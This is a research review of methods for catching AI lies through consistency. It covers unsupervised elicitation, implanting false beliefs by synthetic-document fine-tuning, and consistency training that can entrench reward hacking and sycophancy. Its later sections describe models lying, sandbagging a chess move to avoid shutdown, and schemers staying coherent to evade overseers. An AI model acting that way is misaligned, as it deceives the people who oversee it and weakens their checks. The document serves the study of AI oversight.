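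The method therefore can't find a concept that the model has no reason to consider. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, then had ICM label which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. They also say that people still need to check whether the model has interpreted a task as intended.

### When another feature is more prominent than truth

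ICM found nothing useful in the sun poems. A model could also settle on the wrong concept and label everything by it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) looks for this failure in several methods, including CCS and a method similar to ICM that needs less compute. That method repeatedly puts the model's earlier labels into a prompt and asks for new ones. Its labels were about as accurate as ICM's in previous work, but the paper does not test ICM itself.

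Canavan and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, whether political statements were factually correct. Every method except ensembles of PCA probes produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth. On maths problems, adding a character who agreed with one of the two solutions cut the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense by less than two. They suggest that a feature does more damage when it is more prominent to the model.

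Rare cases were another problem, which matters for an overseer because lies may be rare too. The researchers trained the methods on computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe, then tested whether they could tell safe commands from malicious ones. None of the methods that learned from these commands exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained instead on an easy labelled task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model.

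The methods were also nearly as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about maths. Combining several probes or adding easy labelled examples helped only in some cases. Developers would use these methods mainly where no answer key exists, so they might not notice such failures.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why coherence often helps anyway. It treats ICM, debate and similar methods as ways of finding behaviour that is jointly likely under a pre-trained model. When a developer has only a few correct labels, many possible models fit them, and preferring the most coherent one helps to avoid a model that fits the labels by accident. According to the paper, a pre-trained model gives the best worst-case guarantee of any available starting point, because it approximates the source of the data better than the alternatives.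 Falsehoods that are common and consistent in the training data remain a problem, since they could also be likely under a pre-trained model.

### Implanting a false belief

Developers can also create a coherent falsehood on purpose. In synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false statement as true, and the developer trains another model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used this method to implant 24 false facts in separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Each copy trained on 40,000 such documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The facts ranged from plausible recent events to obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

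One false fact was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues tested how far the belief had spread by asking for smart-oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on baking temperature only through wear on the ovens. The implanted facts generally affected all three kinds of answer, although the most obvious falsehoods had less effect on practical tasks. The false law of gravity even changed estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

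Some of this spread came from the training material. Before generating the documents, the researchers wrote a description of a world in which the fact was true, including its causes and consequences. Training on varied documents also worked better than training on paraphrases of that description.

Most of the implanted beliefs persisted under questioning. Telling a model that it had just been trained on something false, and asking what it really believed, only slightly reduced its use of the implanted fact. In four-turn debates, Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions and argued for the truth, but the trained models usually kept to the falsehood and sometimes tried to persuade Claude. By contrast, models that had only read the false fact in a prompt often used it in related tasks but abandoned it when challenged. Qwen3-32B rarely rejected its implanted facts, even when it could reason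 for up to 1,200 tokens.

Models' answers were less consistent when the falsehood was obvious. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An overseer could catch that contradiction by giving the model both tasks.

Slocum and colleagues also checked the models' internal states. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted facts as true. In a stricter test, probes trained on other implanted facts, both true and false, identified most of the falsehoods. However, they missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated shortly before. Identifying a false fact did not prove that the model disbelieved it, because the probe may have detected some other trace left by the synthetic documents.

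Training a model on a falsehood does not always change its related beliefs. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, an exploratory forum post, used probes to estimate the probability of beliefs in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. In the smaller model, the expected consequences of the false belief became more probable in all three experiments, but some unrelated beliefs changed too. In the larger model, training on false baking instructions raised the estimated probability of the target belief by 0.38 but changed that of its expected consequences by only −0.02. Training on the claim that the results of calculations depend on location raised the probability of the target belief by 0.54 and that of its consequences by 0.16. Each figure for consequences is an average over only 20 statements.

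The training can also disturb beliefs unrelated to the implanted one. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, used synthetic documents to give Qwen3-14B hidden habits, such as promoting itself. Afterwards, the probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%, and the probability it gave to the Tyrell Corporation, a fictional company, being real rose from 3% to 53%. Nutter and colleagues reduced this drift by training the pre-trained version of the model and adding the resulting changes to the finished one. With five implanted false facts, this method avoided 73% of the drift towards treating made-up things as real, and the implanted beliefs were slightly weaker (82 against 93 out of 100). Starting each training document with a special tag, as Slocum and colleagues had done, also removed much of the drift.

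A model with an implanted false belief is not lying if it still answers 450°F when asked what it really believes. A lie detector would be right not to flag that answer, even though it is wrong. These experiments show that a model can hold a false belief coherently, but not whether a model that knows the truth can lie as coherently.

A more recent method makes the two harder to separate. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document began with a tag containing the relevant fact. They wanted the model to believe any new fact placed in the tag, and counted a success only if the model used the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, the success rate rose from 9% before training to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with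 10,000.

For facts about the period its training data covered, the model inferred consequences and made estimates nearly as well as models trained on each fact separately. It gave up the facts more easily when a user pushed back. Sutradhar and Roger also translated its internal activations into words and looked for terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These appeared often when the original model read a false fact in the tag, but hardly at all in the trained model. In a further experiment, they rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag. They warn that this makes their success rate a less reliable measure of belief.

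If a model gives opposite answers with and without the tag, an overseer could mistake a changed belief for a lie, as with Gemini when it was told that it was Qwen.

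## Consistency training applied to misaligned models

If consistent answers can be false, training a faulty model to be more consistent could strengthen the fault. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this at UK AISI in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They trained known faults into open-weight models, applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured whether each fault became more or less common.

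A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault in order to study it. Africa and Mani made 108 of them. They made 100 by giving each of four faults to five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each combination. They made the other eight by giving each fault to two versions of Llama 3.1 70B, with one seed for each combination.

### Four faults and three phases

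| Fault | Training examples | Test | Average rate before consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Gaming the way a task is scored | 24 tasks, such as code that can cheat its tests | 76.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | Risky financial advice | 56 open questions, mostly on other subjects | 18.0% |
| Spurious correlation | Restaurant reviews in which "ambiance" goes with a good rating | Reviews that break the pattern | 40.3% |
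| Sycophancy | About 20 maths exchanges in which the model confirms a user's correct answer | The same kind of problem with a wrong answer from the user | 77.6% |

Emergent misalignment is when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. The sycophantic models never saw a user give a wrong answer in training, and they learned to confirm whatever the user said.

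Training the fault into the model was the first phase. In the second, the model answered about 500 new prompts, and a consistency method turned its answers into training examples, or labels. In the third, Africa and Mani fine-tuned the model on those labels and measured the fault again. Five of the seven methods work this way:

- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average log probability per token.
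- Diverse decoding produces three answers with different search procedures, and a separate small model picks the best.
- Multi-view consistency keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in another format, such as step-by-step reasoning.
- Self-refinement has the model write a draft and then improve it.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its own answer from 0 to 5 and puts the score in the label.

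The other two, BCT and ACT, train the model to respond to a prompt with a cue as it would to the same prompt without the cue.

### When picking the best answer increases a fault

Africa and Mani proved a condition under which selection makes a fault more common. Suppose a method draws k outputs independently and keeps the one with the highest score. If higher-scoring outputs are more likely to be faulty, the selected output is at least as likely to be faulty as a random one, and the risk never falls as k grows. If higher-scoring outputs are less likely to be faulty, the reverse holds. The proof uses the fact that the highest of k scores tends to be higher than a single score, so selection favours properties associated with high scores.

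Suppose a model gives faulty outputs 20% of the time and the method picks the highest-scoring of k = 3 outputs. If faulty outputs always score higher than sound ones, the method picks a sound output only when all three are sound, which has a probability of 0.8³, or 51.2%, so the fault rate rises to 48.8%. With k = 10, it would rise to 89.3%. If faulty outputs always score lower, the method picks one only when all three are faulty, so the fault rate with k = 3 falls to 0.2³, or 0.8%.

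The effect is smaller when high scores are less strongly linked to faults. Suppose 30% of outputs in the upper half of the scores are faulty and 10% of those in the lower half. The highest-scoring of three outputs comes from the upper half 87.5% of the time, so the fault rate is 0.875 × 30% + 0.125 × 10%, or 27.5%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact size of the change:

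change in fault rate = k × covariance(F, U^(k − 1))

F is 1 for a faulty output and 0 for a sound one, and U is the share of the model's outputs that score no higher than the given output. In the example where faulty outputs always score higher, the covariance is 0.096. Three times that is 0.288, which equals the rise in the share of faulty outputs from 20% to 48.8%. Shapira and colleagues apply the formula to reward models trained on human preferences. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model may score agreement highly, and selection then makes the model more sycophantic.

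The proposition describes the labels, not the model that Africa and Mani then train on them. Of their five labeling methods, only self-confidence matches the proposition's assumptions exactly. Diverse decoding doesn't draw its candidates from the same distribution, and the other three don't pick the highest-scoring candidate.

### How the faults changed

The table gives the share of runs in which each fault became less common, across all seven methods, and the average change in percentage points. The column for the label methods leaves out the 70B models.

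| Fault | Runs in which it fell | Label methods | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% of 175 | −9.1 | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% of 160 | −1.8 | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% of 173 | −0.3 | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% of 174 | +4.2 | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The paper's text reports 602 runs, but the appendix's figures bring the total to 682, because the text includes 80 runs for BCT and ACT together and the appendix lists 80 for each.

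Africa and Mani prefer the share of runs in which a fault fell to the average change, because results varied so much. The remaining runs include those with no change, so although sycophancy fell in 25% of runs, it didn't necessarily rise in the other 75%. The runs also aren't independent, because there are only 27 model organisms per fault and each went through up to seven methods. The paper's significance tests therefore probably overstate the certainty.

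The paper reports two different figures for how much diverse decoding reduced reward hacking, 27.7 points and 21.5 points. The larger figure averages 25 runs on the smaller models. The other appears to average 27 runs, including one on each of the two 70B models. If both figures are right, reward hacking rose by about 56 points on average in the two 70B runs.

BCT and ACT also account for much of the overall result on reward hacking. Reward hacking fell in 39 of their 40 runs, compared with 72 of 135 runs (53%) for the five label methods, which is close to the rate expected by chance.

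### Lost faults and lost abilities

A model that has stopped giving usable answers will also stop cheating, so the large falls in reward hacking after BCT and ACT may be partly a loss of ability. Some tasks in the reward-hacking test check only whether the response contains a leaked password, so a garbled response would pass as honest. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, the models scored 26% after BCT and 28% after ACT. Models trained with the label methods scored about 52%. Han and colleagues saw a similar collapse in one of their BCT models.

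The MMLU scores used as evidence on ability are inconsistent. They average 52% for every label method, but between 25% and 42% in a breakdown by base model that also covers 482 runs.

A loss of ability could also distort the sycophancy result, but in an unknown direction. The judge, GPT-4o, had to classify each response as either agreeing with the user's wrong answer or correcting it, with no option for responses that did neither.

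Emergent misalignment is hard to measure in models of this size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mainly in those with over 200 billion parameters. Africa and Mani's models started at 18%, and the label methods lowered that by less than two points on average. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the usual measure changes with the judge and the cut-off, and doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of capability. Africa and Mani checked the cut-off by re-scoring 75 runs at five different values, and misalignment fell in at least 96% of the runs at every value. This supports the direction of the result, but their paper doesn't explain why this share is so much higher than the 72% in its main analysis.

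Models complied more with harmful requests after consistency training. Their average score on StrongREJECT, a safety test that measures this compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who checked only for reward hacking could miss this increase. (One passage in the appendix treats higher scores as safer, but the main text treats them as more harmful, which matches what the test measures.)

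### Are stable faults reinforced?

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that stay the same when the prompt or sampling changes, and weakens faults that don't. This could happen when a method trains a model on its most common answer. Suppose the model gives the same honest answer 40% of the time and cheats the other 60%, split evenly among six ways of cheating. The honest answer is the most common, so training favours it. If all the cheating took one form, training would favour cheating instead.

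*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this kind of reinforcement with honest errors. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was trained on its own most common answers to very hard maths problems. Nearly all those answers were wrong. During training, the share of samples that gave the most common answer approached 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

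Africa and Mani compared the labels that 8B and 70B models produced for the same prompts, for each of the faults they studied. The two models' labels differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The sycophantic replies followed a rigid template of validation and praise, whereas the reward hacks ranged from guessing test cases to repeating a question to inflate a count. This comparison is indirect because it measures disagreement between two models, not how one model's behaviour changes across prompts. The sycophancy prompts were also all similar maths problems, which may explain some of the uniformity in the replies.

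#### The flat score curves

If selection caused the changes, faulty outputs should tend to score higher or lower than sound ones. Africa and Mani sorted outputs by score into ten equal groups and found that the fault rate usually varied by less than 10 percentage points. For diverse decoding on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, the reward hacking rate ranged from 47% to 56% across the groups. Even if that rate rose steadily with the score, picking the highest-scoring of three outputs would raise it by only about two points.

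The main exception was reward hacking in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where the highest-scoring outputs were the least faulty. Africa and Mani link this pattern to the increase in reward hacking at 70B, but under their own proposition it should lead to a decrease. Reward hacking in the 8B model did fall, by 14.9 points on average. However, selection can explain little of that fall, because the rate of reward hacking varied only from about 86% to 93% across the range of scores.

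Reward hacking in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B also fell when there was only one candidate per prompt, and so nothing to select. The reported falls for three methods were between 14.6 and 22.0 percentage points, compared with 7.3 to 9.8 with 16 candidates. These sizes are doubtful because the paper gives the model's starting rate as 22.78% here but about 76% elsewhere. In a related experiment, the reported fall is 39 points from the same stated rate of 22.78%, which is impossible.

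#### Plain self-training

As a control, Africa and Mani also fine-tuned four of the smaller models on a single answer per prompt, generated by always taking the most probable next token, with no scoring or filtering. This shows how much of the effect comes from training on the model's own output.

| Fault | Self-training: runs in which it fell | Average change | Label methods: runs in which it fell | Average change |
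|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 70% | −7.1 | 58% | −9.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 80% | −0.8 | 61% | −1.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 40% | +1.2 | 46% | −0.3 |
| Sycophancy | 30% | −0.7 | 24% | +4.2 |

Plain self-training reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment in most runs, so a method can have this effect without enforcing consistency. But diverse decoding lowered reward hacking by 28.9 points more than self-training did in matched runs.

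Africa and Mani conclude that selecting or revising answers contributes to the rise in sycophancy. The average changes support this, but the shares of runs are similar, at 30% and 24%. Multi-view consistency may be the most useful comparison, because it generates answers deterministically, as the control does, and then filters them. Sycophancy was 7.2 points higher with the filter than without it (p = 0.042), which fits the idea that a stable fault survives filtering. However, multi-view consistency was the only label method that differed significantly from the control on sycophancy, and one such result could be due to chance.

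When Africa and Mani used a separate reward model to pick the labels, the effect was similar but smaller. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, but the average increase was just 1.5 points.

Africa and Mani's preferred explanation for most of the changes is that the labels differ from what the model would normally write, and that training on them shifts the model's behaviour in general. They propose measuring this shift with the KL divergence between the labels and the model's usual outputs. KL divergence is never negative, so it can't be used to predict whether a fault will grow or shrink. They also don't test whether larger shifts go with larger changes, and they say that a complete causal account remains open.

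The shift could involve a superficial feature such as response length. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost at once. When lengths were equalised, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Africa and Mani limited their labels to 256 tokens and report no control for length.

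### The answer to the clean prompt

Irpan and colleagues had found that ACT reduced sycophancy, but here ACT increased it. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, which usually gave sound answers to clean prompts. The sycophantic model organisms often gave faulty answers even to clean prompts, so training could copy those faults.

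Africa and Mani's own example doesn't fully fit this account. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the cued prompt adds the user's wrong answer, 14. The clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so a faulty reply to it would have to be a wrong calculation or misplaced praise. The paper doesn't report how often the models gave either.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* gives clearer evidence that the clean answers matter. It used three models that reliably behaved badly under a particular system prompt and almost never without it. BCT trained them to respond to that prompt as they did without it, and the bad behaviour fell to near zero in all three because the clean answers were sound.

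*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared BCT, ACT, rate matching and attention matching on two ordinary instruction-tuned models. All four methods made the models less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion. But correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had learned to give suggestions less weight without learning to judge whether they were correct. The effect also depended on where the suggestion appeared. Training always put it before the question, and when it came at the end of the prompt instead, ACT and attention matching removed less than a tenth of the sycophancy.

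### Instruction-tuned and larger models

The rise in sycophancy occurred mostly in one model, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. With the label methods, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in that model and fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning with human feedback protects against the effect.

That conclusion rests on one pair of models. The average rise across the five smaller models was 4.2 points, but nearly all of it came from one model, which rose 19.8 points. The other four must have averaged a rise of less than half a point. They include Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, which also appear to be base models, so the lack of instruction tuning may not explain Llama's vulnerability.

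The 70B results differ from those of the smaller models. With the label methods, reward hacking fell in none of ten runs and rose by 23.0 points on average. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten, by an average of 22.2 points, and the spurious correlation fell in nine. Sycophancy fell in four but rose by 8.2 points on average. Each set of ten runs comes from only two model organisms, one per version of the model, so a quirk of either could affect half the results.

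Africa and Mani suggest, but didn't measure, that larger models hack rewards more coherently, which would make the fault stable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that emergent misalignment is more severe in larger models, so the same reasoning would seem to apply to it, yet it disappeared more reliably at 70B. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to measure how stable a fault is before consistency training and predict the result from that.

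All four faults came from short, deliberate fine-tuning, and faults that arise during ordinary development may respond differently. Africa and Mani also did not test deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to protect goals its developers don't want. They expect it to be coherent and goal-directed, so if their explanation is right, consistency training would strengthen it.

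## Whether consistency training makes lies harder to catch

Consistency training changed how often the models in Africa and Mani's experiment showed a fault such as sycophancy. An overseer who looks for contradictions also needs to know how the training affects the lies that remain.

No published experiment appears to have measured the violation rates of honest and lying answers before and after consistency training. Africa and Mani come closest, but they counted faulty answers, not the contradictions among them. So far there are only arguments about what the training should reward and experiments on how well models keep up a lie without such training.

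### Three possible outcomes

Consistency training might remove only the coding agent's honest errors. The agent would still falsely report having run a set of software tests, but when the overseer asked about the results file, it would truthfully answer that there is none. Its violation rate would fall when it is honest and stay the same when it lies, so the detection gap would widen.

The training might instead make the agent better at fitting its answers to whatever it has already said, true or false. It might then invent a results file and add that 212 tests passed. Within that conversation, the gap in coherence between its lies and its honest answers is close to zero, so asking more questions won't expose the lie. But the agent makes up these details as it goes, so a copy of it in a separate conversation might say that 180 tests passed.

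The training might instead teach the agent a fixed set of false answers that it gives whenever it can gain from lying. Separate copies of the agent would then agree with each other on 212 tests. Their answers would contradict only those the agent gives when it has nothing to gain from lying.

| Outcome | Contradictions within one conversation | Contradictions between copies that have the same reason to lie | Contradictions with answers given when lying doesn't pay |
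|---|---|---|---|
| Only honest errors disappear | Many | Many | Many |
| Lies become as coherent as honest answers | Few | Many, in the invented details | Many |
| The model learns a separate account | Few | Few | Many |

The comparison in the last column works in all three cases, but it is the hardest to make because the overseer has to find a situation in which the model sees no reason to lie. Smith and colleagues cite the common argument that a sufficiently capable schemer, an AI that deceives strategically to get past its overseers' checks, would behave almost exactly like an honest model. Even if the answers differ between situations, the reason may be that the model's beliefs changed with the prompt.

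Reading the model's internal states may not show which it is. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published lie-detection probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods, particularly when they had to separate true from false answers by the same character. Many also tracked features that correlated with truth in their training data, such as whether the model was following instructions. A separate account that a model keeps for situations where lying is rewarded could look much like such a character in the model's internal states, although a character's false beliefs are not lies.

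### The argument over coherent but unfaithful models

Pres and colleagues' position paper argues for training models to be consistent, but also describes how this could go wrong. A model that has to act and describe itself consistently in every context could learn each case separately, but it would be simpler to learn one representation of what it is, what it tends to do and how people treat it over time. This self-model could help it recognise when someone is training or testing it. If the model has also learned a policy that is "coherent yet unfaithful", such as appearing aligned under scrutiny, it could use the self-model to anticipate oversight.

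Pres and colleagues don't consider this objection decisive, and they expect more consistent models to be easier to oversee. A model that has learned to describe its own behaviour faithfully might report that it intends to deceive, and they point out that researchers have already seen a misaligned model report its misalignment. They also argue that deception becomes harder to sustain, and easier for an auditor to find, if the consistency constraints cover a rich enough set of inputs and evaluations.

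Neither side has supported its argument with an experiment. Pres and colleagues also accept that consistent behaviour doesn't guarantee honesty, and they advise developers to use human ratings of consistency sparingly, because plausible explanations easily persuade people. A model trained on such ratings could learn to explain away contradictions.

### Extending a lie to its consequences

A lie can affect the answers to any number of follow-up questions, and the model has to make all of those answers fit the lie to avoid contradicting itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each answer has a 95% chance of fitting the rest of the story when the model is lying and a 99% chance when it is honest. If the answers are independent, 20 answers will all fit 36% of the time when the model is lying and 82% of the time when it is honest. If training raises the two chances to 99% and 99.9%, those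 figures become 82% and 98%. The lying model is still more likely to contradict itself than the honest one, but most lies would now produce no contradiction in 20 questions.

The argument for rich constraints also applies during training, because each contradiction lowers the reward. Suppose the lie about the tests earns the agent 1 point from some other part of its training, but breaks ten constraints and loses 0.2 points for each. The agent then ends up 1 point worse off than if it had been honest. But it can avoid the 2-point penalty by also answering the ten related questions falsely, to match the lie. If nobody checks those answers, it keeps the 1 point, and lying earns more than honesty.

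Checking some of the answers can make honesty score higher again. If the developer compares six of the ten with the machine's log and deducts at least 0.2 points for each false one, the agent loses at least 1.2 points on those six, whether it contradicts itself or extends the lie. More constraints therefore make lying less rewarding only where they link the lie to answers that someone can check, or that the model can't easily change for some other reason.

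Many of an agent's lies lead to answers that an overseer can check. For example, the overseer can disprove a false story about a test run by reading the log, even if the story is coherent. Consistency training might make that check more useful, because one confirmed fact rules out more of a story when its parts have to agree with each other. The argument for rich constraints is much weaker for lies about the agent's own reasoning, where the overseer may have nothing to check.

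It is also hard to rely on a lie having too many consequences for a model to learn. When Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in models, even remotely related answers were affected. Those models seem to have believed the false facts, though. A model that knows the truth would have to give the false answers while keeping the true ones for other occasions, which may be harder.

### Whether the model lies during training

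Consistency training can act only on the answers a model gives during training. If the model never lies then, the effect on its lies elsewhere depends on what it learned. Better recall of facts about birds, for example, would do little to help it lie. But a general habit of keeping answers in line with earlier ones could help it keep its lies consistent, as well as its true answers.

If the model does lie during training, the effect depends on what its answers are trained to match. BCT would train the model towards the answer it gives when the prompt offers no reason to lie. If that answer is truthful, the training could remove the lie itself. Rewarding agreement alone would reward any consistent set of answers, including false ones.

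Small differences between prompts can greatly change how often a model lies. In *Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception*, GPT-5 would get $4 million if it lied and $3 million if it didn't. It lied 26% of the time when the scenario presented the difference as a loss, and 2% of the time when it was presented as a gain. A developer who collected 1,000 answers to the gain version would have about 20 lies to train on, compared with about 260 from the loss version. The training could then make the model's answers very consistent while hardly affecting its behavior in the situations where it lies most.

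### Whether the model would admit to lying

Asking earlier models whether they had lied was a poor way to catch lies. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5 never admitted to a lie when they asked "Did you just lie?"

More recent models do better. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled examples from open-weight models in 12 settings and asked models to judge whether the assistant in each conversation had lied. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts. Gemma-3-27B scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the wording of the request, and smaller models were close to chance. Models of every size did better when asked about "the AI in this conversation" than when asked about themselves.

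In the same study, Hopkins and colleagues tested fairly directly whether models can learn to report their lies. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to answer correctly when asked whether they had lied. On the types of lie in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than prompting alone. Training on a wider mix of lies didn't help.

One explanation is that a model may not have access to the cause of its answer. In one of the settings, a star marked a wrong option after earlier examples in which starred options were correct. The model chose the starred option and justified it with an argument about the subject. If the process that writes the explanation has no access to the star's effect, the model can't report that effect, however faithful it has learned to be. This would not apply to a model that plans a lie in its written reasoning,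 so the hope of Pres and colleagues may be better founded for deliberate lies than for explanations like this one.

### Consistent beliefs in larger models

Even without consistency training, models have become more consistent as developers have made them larger and trained them to follow instructions. Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues measured this in two ways in *Tall Tales at Different Scales* (2023). They asked models for the same fact in several wordings, using questions from the PARAREL dataset. They also wrote scenarios in which a model's choice reveals what it believes. For example, a model that believes bananas contain more potassium than apples will suggest a banana over an apple as a snack for someone who needs potassium.

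| Model | Same answer across wordings | Same belief across scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | Below 10% | About 50% (chance) |
| First instruction-tuned version | 44% | 58% |
| Later instruction-tuned versions | Up to 75% | Up to 80% |
| GPT-4 with extra computation per answer | Above 90% | Above 90% |

These were preliminary results from 10 questions and 12 beliefs, with 10 scenarios for each belief. The smaller models may have been inconsistent because they didn't know the answers.

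*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception, connects this trend with lying. According to its summary of the project, the factors that made models more consistent also made them better at lying about only one topic after training that encouraged this. This combination should worry an overseer because a model that lies selectively gives fewer signs of being unreliable in general. But larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways, and the extra consistency may not be what made their lies more selective. The project also didn't measure how often the lies contradicted other answers.

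*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) found that deception on ordinary prompts tended to decrease with size among open-weight models, though size explained only about a third of the variation. Newer versions of a model were sometimes more deceptive than older ones and sometimes less. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* found that when training included a lie detector, larger models also had less undetected deception, with a rate of 14% at 405 billion parameters compared with 34% at 1 billion.

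### How well models keep to a lie

Researchers have studied lies that a model is prompted to tell, lies it is fine-tuned to tell, and lies it tells without either. Results for one kind may not apply to the others. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For each kind, a direction in the model's activations separated honest from deceptive answers. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, where 1 means identical and chance is about 0.01. Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed deception with 98% accuracy, but probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 89% on spontaneous deception.

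#### Instructed lies

Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025), in *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, told models to deceive the user consistently throughout a conversation. They used 600 trivia, translation and arithmetic questions. After a false answer, they gave the model an unrelated task and then a follow-up question. For trivia, the follow-up reworded the original question. For translation and arithmetic, it built on the false answer, so the model had to work out what else should be false.

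OpenAI's o1 lied in 71% of its first answers when the instruction was in the system prompt. After those lies, it lied again 91% of the time, and 75% of the second lies were consistent with the first, so it kept up a consistent story after about 68% of its first lies. GPT-4o lied less often at first, but up to 88% of its repeated lies were consistent.

Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, lied in 80 to 99% of their first answers but in only 7 to 8% of their follow-up answers. Only about half of those second lies matched the first, so the models kept up a consistent story in 3 to 5% of cases. An overseer who asked one more question would nearly always have seen a contradiction.

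All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the weaker results arose because it is hard to remember the instruction and reason from the earlier falsehood at the same time. If so, newer models should do better even without consistency training. The test also took place within single conversations, where the model could reread its own lie, so it provides little evidence about whether separate copies would invent the same details.

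#### Trained lies

Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to answer questions about short passages, using a judge model that marked true answers about fruit as false and false ones as true. The trained models gave false answers about fruit. To see whether they were lying, the researchers changed the passage. If a model contradicts the original passage, then changes its answer to contradict the new version too, it must be using the true answer to choose the false one.

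GPT-3.5, trained in this way, also defended its falsehoods without being trained to do so. After reading that apples are round, it answered that they are square, and when asked if it was sure, it said they are "definitely square". But its answers to related questions did not always fit its lies. It claimed that bananas are green, and suggested an apple when someone wanted to paint a fruit in their daughter's favourite colour, yellow. When an artist wanted "a splash of yellow life" in a still life, however, it suggested a banana. An overseer comparing the two suggestions would have found the contradiction. These are individual examples, so they don't give a violation rate.

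Pacchiardi and colleagues come closer to showing how training can affect the coherence of a lie. They fine-tuned one version of GPT-3 on single false answers and another on false answers followed by a confirmation. They then asked both versions 14 follow-up questions, such as "Are you sure about that?" The first version stood by its lies 47% of the time and the second 100% of the time, so training on confirmations stopped the model from contradicting its lies when asked about them.

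That training directly rewarded the model for confirming lies, which consistency training isn't designed to do. The questions were also easy to answer consistently, because the model could stand by any claim without working out what followed from it. Still, a consistency reward that covered a model's lies as well as its honest answers could create similar pressure to confirm lies.

Vaugrante and colleagues trained models to mislead on one subject out of five. GPT-4o then gave misleading answers 65% of the time on the chosen subjects and 3% of the time on the others. The researchers did not test how these models responded to follow-up questions.

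#### Spontaneous lies

Hopkins and colleagues' 12 settings mostly put models under pressure instead of telling them to lie. In one, a model found the best move in a chess position when told it was a strong player. When told it would be shut down for playing too well, it chose a worse move and stood by it when asked to reconsider. Models also sometimes stuck to other lies when questioned in a chat.

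Standing by a falsehood doesn't show that a model plans to deceive. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, because whining gets it into the garden. If the dog keeps doing this when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and isn't thinking about what the owner believes. A model that repeats a false answer after "Are you sure?" could also be acting from habit. Hopkins and colleagues had trouble even deciding which answers were lies, and about a quarter of their labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information.

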